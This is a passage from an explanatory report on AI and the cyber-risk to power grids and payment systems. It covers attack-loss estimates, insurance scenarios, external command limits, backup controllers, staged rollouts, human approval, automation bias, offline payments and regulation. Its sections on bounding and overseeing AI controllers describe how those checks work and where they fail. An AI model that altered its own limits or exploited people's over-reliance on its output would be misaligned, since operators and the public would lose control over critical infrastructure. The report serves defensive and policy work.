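| Small utilities, without AI | 20 | 3 | 5% | $2 million | 3 | $6 million |
| Small utilities, with AI | 40 | 6 | 5% | $2 million | 12 | $24 million |
| Large utilities, without AI | 2 | 1 | 1% | $1 billion | 0.02 | $20 million |
| Large utilities, with AI | 2 | 1 | 4% | $1 billion | 0.08 | $80 million |

Expected losses quadruple in both cases, but the increase would be easy to see only at small utilities, which would suffer 12 successful attacks a year instead of three. Large utilities would suffer one every 12 or 13 years instead of one every 50. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 45% chance of ten years without any. Ten years without one would therefore give an insurer or regulator little evidence about whether AI had made large attacks more likely.

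The models depend heavily on judgement. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases than the human experts did and were more certain. Neither test measures whether an AI system understands a power grid. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that critics could identify which assumption they disputed, which is harder with a general statement that a risk is high.

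### Lloyd's two scenarios

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published disaster scenarios for a power grid and a payment system, both developed with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In the 2015 grid scenario, *Business Blackout*, malware damages generators on the Eastern Interconnection, which the Council on Foreign Relations says serves roughly half of the United States. According to Insurance Journal, the blackout leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington D.C. without power and costs as much as $1 trillion, of which insurers might pay more than $70 billion. Households, businesses and governments would therefore bear most of the loss.

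In the payment scenario of October 2023, an attack on a major financial payment system disrupts business worldwide. Lloyd's estimated a loss of $3.5 trillion in global output over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The extreme version must carry little weight, since the average is so close to the bottom of that range.

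| | US blackout (2015) | Payment system (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Malware damages 50 or more generators | An attack disrupts payments worldwide |
| Highest loss | About $1 trillion | $16 trillion |
| What the loss measures | US output over five years | Global output over five years |
| Role of AI | None specified | None specified |

The trillion-dollar figures are not comparable with GovAI's $100 billion. In the middle version of the grid scenario, the loss is $544 billion over five years, but only $130 billion of it is direct. Operators in that version restore half of the supply within three days and 90% within 21. If they restore power at a steady pace between those dates, the average person loses power for seven to eight days. That comes to about 17 billion person-hours, at a direct cost of $7.60 each. Lloyd's and GovAI therefore roughly agree on the cost of a blackout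 this size, and the much larger headline figure comes mainly from its effects on the economy in later years.

The grid scenario is weakest in explaining how the attack would succeed. The malware would have to reach dozens of generators undetected, overcome their protection and damage them at nearly the same time. The Aurora test damaged one small machine, and experts still dispute how far its result applies to large ones. Lloyd's described the event as improbable but technologically possible and deliberately published few details of the method, so outsiders cannot properly check the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another scenario in which losing just nine transformers causes widespread outages. This is compatible with GovAI's estimate of dozens to hundreds of targets, because an attacker needs fewer targets to start a blackout than to make it last a week.

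The payment scenario has a different problem because the world has no single payment system. Banks settle dollars, euros and pounds through separate systems, and customers can sometimes use cash or another card network. A global loss would require either an attack on several systems or a failure that spreads through the banks they share. Eisenbach and colleagues' simulation, in which one American bank stops making payments, suggests that a shortage of money could spread, but it estimates the shortfall in liquidity, not lost output. Lloyd's also has an interest in persuading companies to buy insurance. Neither scenario estimates how likely AI has made such an attack.

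### Hinton's warning and the case for defenders

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible, predicted a major AI incident. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026), summarising his interview with the Guardian, reports two examples, an attack that causes a massive brownout (a partial loss of power) and an event that takes the financial system offline for a week. He thought that the world could recover and that the shock might make political leaders pay attention. Kennedy's *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026) introduces a Channel 4 News interview from later that month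 in which he repeated the comparison.

Press accounts of Hinton's forecast give no probability and do not say how many people would have to lose power for it to come true. GovAI's doubts about a $100 billion attack do not refute him, because a brownout could be far smaller. His financial example is much more demanding. The RBS failure of 2012 lasted that long for some customers but affected only one banking group, and neither the TARGET2 outage of 2020 nor JPMorgan's, two weeks after his interview, lasted a full day. Hinton is an expert on how neural networks learn but has no comparable record on power grids or bank settlement, so his warning adds little to the evidence from the controller campaigns and the cyber ranges.

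When Anthropic released Mythos, it predicted that such models would eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a difficult transition. Anthropic has an interest in that view because it sells these models, but the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made a more general argument for it in 2019. They argued that when both sides invest more, attackers can benefit at first and defenders later, because defenders eventually find most of the weaknesses themselves.

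A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a program has n flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance p of finding any one of them. Defenders patch a share u of the flaws they find. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

E = n · p · (1 − u · p)

The table gives the result for 100 flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if they patch 30% |
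|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 66 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, better AI increases the danger until each side finds half of the flaws, and then reduces it. If they patch less than half of what they find, the danger keeps growing as AI improves. A web browser that updates itself is close to the first case. An industrial controller may be closer to the second, because its owner may have to stop the equipment to install a patch and may keep the same device for 20 years. Defenders of older grid equipment would therefore benefit more from disconnecting controllers from the internet and replacing default passwords, neither of which requires AI, than from finding more flaws.

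## Safeguards and rules for AI in grids and payments since 2023

Disconnecting a controller from the internet keeps intruders out but doesn't protect against a faulty model that the owner installed. Engineers reduce that risk by restricting what the model can do and keeping a backup ready to take over. Thapa and colleagues call this combination "bounded deployment", which consists of narrow permissions, few connections, a way to undo each change, and human approval at chosen points. Most of these methods are older than machine learning. Official guidance now recommends many of them for AI, but few rules require companies to use them.

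### Hard limits outside the model

A small conventional program can check every command before it reaches the equipment. If the model proposes a value u for a setting that is safe between L and U, the program sends

u_safe = min(max(u, L), U)

It can also limit how much the setting changes from one second to the next:

|u_t − u_(t−1)| ≤ r

Suppose a battery may charge or discharge at up to 100 MW and change its power by at most 20 MW a second. If a model's command would switch it from full charging to full discharging at once, the program spreads the change over ten seconds, which gives other controls time to respond.

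Writing the same limits into a language model's instructions gives much weaker protection. Dai and colleagues write that a prompt cannot enforce anything, and that penalties during training make violations rarer but do not rule them out. They also stress that physical limits must hold at every moment of a plan. A schedule that leaves the battery correctly charged at midnight cannot be carried out if it requires more energy at noon than the battery holds.

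An external limit stops an out-of-range command whether it comes from a model error, a wrong setting or an intruder. Commands within the permitted range can still cause harm, as when ten batteries each stay within a 100 MW limit but together overload a line rated at 600 MW. The check also depends on accurate measurements. As with the spending limits of payment agents, the model must not be able to change the limit.

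### A simple controller in reserve

Some dangers build up over several seconds, which gives a second controller time to take over before the grid reaches a limit. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described Simplex, an arrangement in which a complex controller runs the system while engineers keep a simple one, whose behaviour they can verify, on standby. His example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

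The backup has to take over early enough to finish its work:

x_switch = x_max − r·T

Here x_max is the limit, r is the fastest rise engineers expect, and T is the time the backup needs to stop it. If voltage must stay below 435 kV and can rise by 1.5 kV a second, a backup that needs four seconds must take over at 429 kV.

This arrangement protects against bad orders from a learned controller, and a timer can trigger the switch if the controller stops responding. It fails if the disturbance is faster than the engineers assumed. At 4 kV a second, voltage would reach 445 kV before the backup took effect, above the highest voltage at which Spanish plants had to stay connected in 2025. A lower switching point gives more protection, but the backup then takes over on ordinary days and the company loses much of the learned controller's benefit. False measurements can cause both controllers to act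 wrongly, and the backup cannot help if every device it could switch on is already running.

### Trials without authority and staged releases

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers and controllers that act on physical equipment. In it, nine security agencies from seven countries recommend that companies test a model first on test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production.

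A cautious company can first run the model in parallel, recording its answers without acting on them. This exposes missing inputs and regular errors at little risk. If the model makes no serious error in n independent cases, its true error rate p is probably below about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%. For a year of hourly forecasts, or 8,760 cases, the upper limit is 0.034%, equivalent to about three hours with serious errors a year.

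That reassurance holds only if the errors are independent. If the model fails only in a frost that comes one winter in ten, a one-year trial has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A parallel run also cannot show how the grid would react to the model's decisions or, at a bank, whether purchases that only the old model refused were genuine.

In a staged release, like those CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 failure, a new model first decides only a small share of cases. For example, the new model at the bank with 1,000,000 payments a day wrongly refuses 3% of good payments instead of 0.5%. If it handles 1% of payments, refusals in that group rise from about 59 to 309 on the first day, and the bank can withdraw the model after about 250 extra wrong refusals instead of 25,000.

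Faults that appear only when many copies of a model run at once can go unnoticed in the early stages of a rollout. A first stage of four would look like a success for the controllers that overcorrect an imbalance when ten of them act at once. Companies also have to rehearse reverting to the old version, as RBS learned in 2012. Reverting stops further bad decisions but does not recover settled payments or reconnect customers.

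### Independent relays and manual operation

A protection relay with its own sensor, power supply and fixed limit opens the breaker when a reading passes that limit, regardless of any command from an AI model. This can protect a generator from a bad command, as a synchronism-check relay could have done in the Aurora test. But relays cannot keep customers supplied with power, and they helped spread the cascading blackouts of 2003 and 2025.

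The relay's value depends on whether it fails independently of the controller. If the controller issues a damaging command once in ten years and the relay fails one time in 100, damage occurs about once in 1,000 years. If the cause of the bad command also disables the relay in 5% of cases, damage occurs about once in 170 years. A shared cause is realistic, since the intruders in Poland in 2025 also shut down relays at two sites.

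Manual operation works even if every automatic system is down or under an intruder's control, but it is slow. Six crews that each need 45 minutes per substation, including travel, would take seven and a half hours to visit 60. Staff also forget how to do work that a machine normally does. CISA recommends that operators practise without the AI and learn to check its output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or voltage readings. Manual operation cannot stop a fast collapse, so it is mainly useful in recovery.

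### The dispute over human approval

Supporters of human approval want a person to confirm any action with serious consequences. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because operators have knowledge the model lacks and stay in practice by making decisions. Supporters can also point to the Deutsche Bank staff who questioned a misspelled name during the Bangladesh Bank theft.

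Critics answer that grid events happen too fast for people to respond, as in the last half-minute before Spain's grid collapsed in 2025. The 2025 guidance accepts part of this argument, warning that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice.

Payments have a similar problem of scale. In the earlier example, a fraud model flags about 5,900 payments a day. At three minutes each, checking them all would take 37 people working eight hours a day. The model most needs checking when customers' habits change and it starts flagging 3% of good payments, but checking every flagged payment would then take 193 people.

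The other criticism is that people come to accept the machine's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students in a simplified flight simulator monitored gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

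Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a German study published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

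People may miss more failures when they supervise better machines. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 people supervise an automatic engine monitor while doing two other tasks. People whose monitor was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between better and worse periods caught about four-fifths, presumably because they had learned to keep checking.

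None of these experiments tested grid dispatchers, who train for years and work in teams, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. In 2003, however, FirstEnergy's operators also trusted a screen that showed no alarms over several telephone calls. The experiments are still good evidence that human approval alone does not make a recommendation safe.

The design of the approval step matters. In an online experiment with 199 people, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to work harder to get it, for instance by deciding for themselves first. Participants liked these designs least, so a company under pressure to work faster might remove them.

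The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the usefulness of human approval depends on the time available. Approval is useful for the next day's outage plan, when an engineer has hours and can consult separate data. When a system must act within seconds, people have to make their decisions in advance. Dai and colleagues propose giving an AI system authority only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response chosen beforehand, and a named person responsible for escalating problems. They have not tested the proposal in a control room.

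### Limits, delays and stand-in approval in payments

Banks can give people more time than grid operators can. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay might have given the deceived Arup employee time to speak to his real colleagues. The power to delay doesn't help if the bank sees nothing suspicious, and a delay can make an honest customer miss a house purchase. Spending limits on AI agents cap the loss from each mistake but still allow many small wrong payments.

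Stand-in approval costs little compared with the trade it saves. If a card network approves 400,000 payments averaging £30 for a bank during an outage, and 0.2% are fraudulent, the fraud costs £24,000 but £12 million of purchases go ahead. The method does not help if the card network fails, as Visa's did in 2018. It also does not start if the bank's fraud model is running but giving wrong answers, because the network still receives a reply.

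### Offline cards and cash

Offline payment covers a wider failure, in which the shop cannot connect to any outside system. An interview in The Paypers describes the usual trade-off. Either the money is stored on the customer's card or phone, where the bank has less control over it, or the shop accepts a promise of payment and finds out later whether the account could cover it.

Global Finance's *Denmark readies emergency reserve bank* describes a Danish emergency scheme that would let customers pay by card or phone for up to seven days. Shop terminals would store the payments and settle them when the connection returned. The Paypers' *Denmark Nationalbank builds backup bank for cyberattack scenarios* reports that the scheme is in a nationwide pilot and should be fully working at grocery chains and pharmacies by the end of 2026.

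Such a scheme builds up debts. If customers made two million offline payments a day, averaging €30, they would owe €420 million after a week. If 1% of that proved uncollectable, someone would lose €4.2 million. That is a modest price for keeping people fed, but shops need to know beforehand who pays it. The terminals would also stop working in a long blackout once their batteries ran out.

Cash avoids both problems if people already have it. OMFIF's *Don't kill cash* (2026) compares it to an emergency generator because it is the only kind of payment that works without devices or networks. In a 2025 study for the European Central Bank (ECB), Francesca Faella and Alejandro Zamora-Pérez found that cash becomes much more useful in very different crises, including the Iberian blackout. They cite official advice in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland to keep €70 to €100 per household member, or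 enough for about three days of basic needs.

The advice works only if people follow it before an outage. If ten million people each tried to withdraw €70 on the first morning of one, they would need €700 million, or the contents of 7,000 cash machines holding €100,000 each. Finland is looking into cash machines that would keep working through digital disruptions.

### The survey of 25 central banks

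Few central banks think their countries are ready for a complete failure of payment systems. Jones (2026), in *Central banks concerned about global payments systems attacks, study shows*, reports on a survey of 25 central banks published on 1 December by the monetary policy think tank OMFIF and the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient. Over 70% said that a 24-hour "total failure" of key payment systems would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Only 8% expected offline payment to be widely available in that case. The rest were evenly divided between those who expected no offline payment and those who expected a limited or proprietary form.

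The sample is small, and one of the 25 central banks probably did not answer that question, since two answers out of 24 make 8% and the remaining 22 can split evenly. The banks were also judging how bad a total failure would be, not how likely it is. Their answers are therefore useful for understanding preparation but are weak evidence on whether AI has raised the risk. According to Jones, the report also warns that cash machines and cash deliveries may not cope with a sudden rise in demand, and that existing offline schemes often cover only urgent purchases such as food, medicine and fuel.

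Giesecke+Devrient sells what the report recommends, which is payment methods that work offline, such as central bank digital currencies (electronic money issued by a central bank). OMFIF's *Offline solutions are integral to the future of digital money* notes that the company and two partners have an agreement with the ECB to supply the offline part of a digital euro. The company has also worked on trials in Ghana and Thailand, according to Finextra's *CBDC pilot projects seeing adoption in Ghana and Thailand*. It therefore had an interest in which questions were in the survey and which remedy the report favoured, though this does not make the central banks' answers false.

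Other evidence is mixed. In its *Payments Report 2026*, the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, judges the resilience of the country's payment system to be generally high, while putting more effort into preparing for war. Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* reports that the settlement systems of 38 central banks had an average of 2.2 unplanned outages in the past year, up from an average of one across 40 central banks the year before. The two groups were not identical, and a few banks with many outages could account for much of the increase.

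### Rules in order of adoption

Only some of the rules on AI in these sectors are binding, and the binding ones cover less than their titles suggest.

| Rule | Adopted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | December 2022 | Binding since January 2025 |
| US Energy and Homeland Security papers | April and November 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Binding; duties for electricity safety components due December 2027 |
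| Joint guidance on operational technology | December 2025 | Voluntary |
| New York order on utilities' AI | September 2026 | Binding duty to report |

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms in the EU to manage technology risk, test changes before making them, and keep a register of their technology suppliers. A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major. DORA treats a fraud model like any other software, so a bank must be able to restore it after a crash, but the law does not limit how many legitimate payments the model may refuse.

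DORA also lets European authorities supervise critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. DORA does not cover operators of payment systems, although it required the European Commission to consider including them. The failures at Visa Europe and TARGET2 both began with such operators, which central banks oversee under separate arrangements.

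The US government papers of 2024 mainly classified risks. In April, the Energy Department described four risks for energy companies: accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI, attacks using AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security advised owners of all kinds of infrastructure to list their uses of AI, measure the risks and assign responsibility for them. A second Homeland Security paper, in November, set out separate duties for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure owners, governments and civil society. None of these papers was binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the April papers.

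### What the EU AI Act covers and exempts

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Its maker must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, and show suitable accuracy and robustness. The system must also allow human oversight, and the law mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed those for electricity until 2 December 2027.

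Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A model that shuts down an overheating transformer would probably qualify, but a demand forecaster might not, even though a bad forecast could leave a country short of power. Systems already in use when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and grid equipment can last for decades.

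The rule on reporting accidents has a similar gap. Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Operators reverse most blackouts within a day, so one that cut off a city for six hours might not count. It would still count under other parts of the definition if it killed someone or badly damaged property.

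The Act classes AI that assesses whether a person deserves credit as high-risk, but it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Lawmakers had some reason for this, because banks are expected to look for fraud under other EU laws. The strict duties for models that refuse people loans will therefore not apply to fraud models that block a person's only card. EU data protection law gives people some right to have a person review a fully automated decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and a single refused purchase may not qualify.

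### The 2025 guidance and the state inquiries

In December 2025, CISA and its partners issued guidance that applies to controllers and also to forecasting and maintenance models, which the AI Act does not cover. They judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They want companies to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, log an AI system's actions separately from those of people, and sign contracts that let the owner switch off AI features in equipment. They also prefer that equipment send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the control network.

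The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. The agencies acknowledge that existing international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for that equipment. Thapa and colleagues find that AI and security frameworks in general also give operators little help with old equipment, models that a supplier controls, or systems that must run continuously.

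New York's binding order requires utilities only to report on their use of AI, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), utilities must report every six months, and the Public Service Commission will use the reports to decide what rules the state needs. The order does not require utilities to test their models or keep a manual alternative, and it does not cover the operator of New York's high-voltage grid, which the federal energy regulator oversees.

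Connecticut may open a similar inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the utility regulator for one in October. Their petition is more detailed, with questions about suppliers, metering, maintenance technology in power plants and the level of human oversight of each system. Such lists would show regulators where several companies depend on the same supplier, but they will probably miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, such as an engineer asking a public chatbot about a fault without the company's knowledge.
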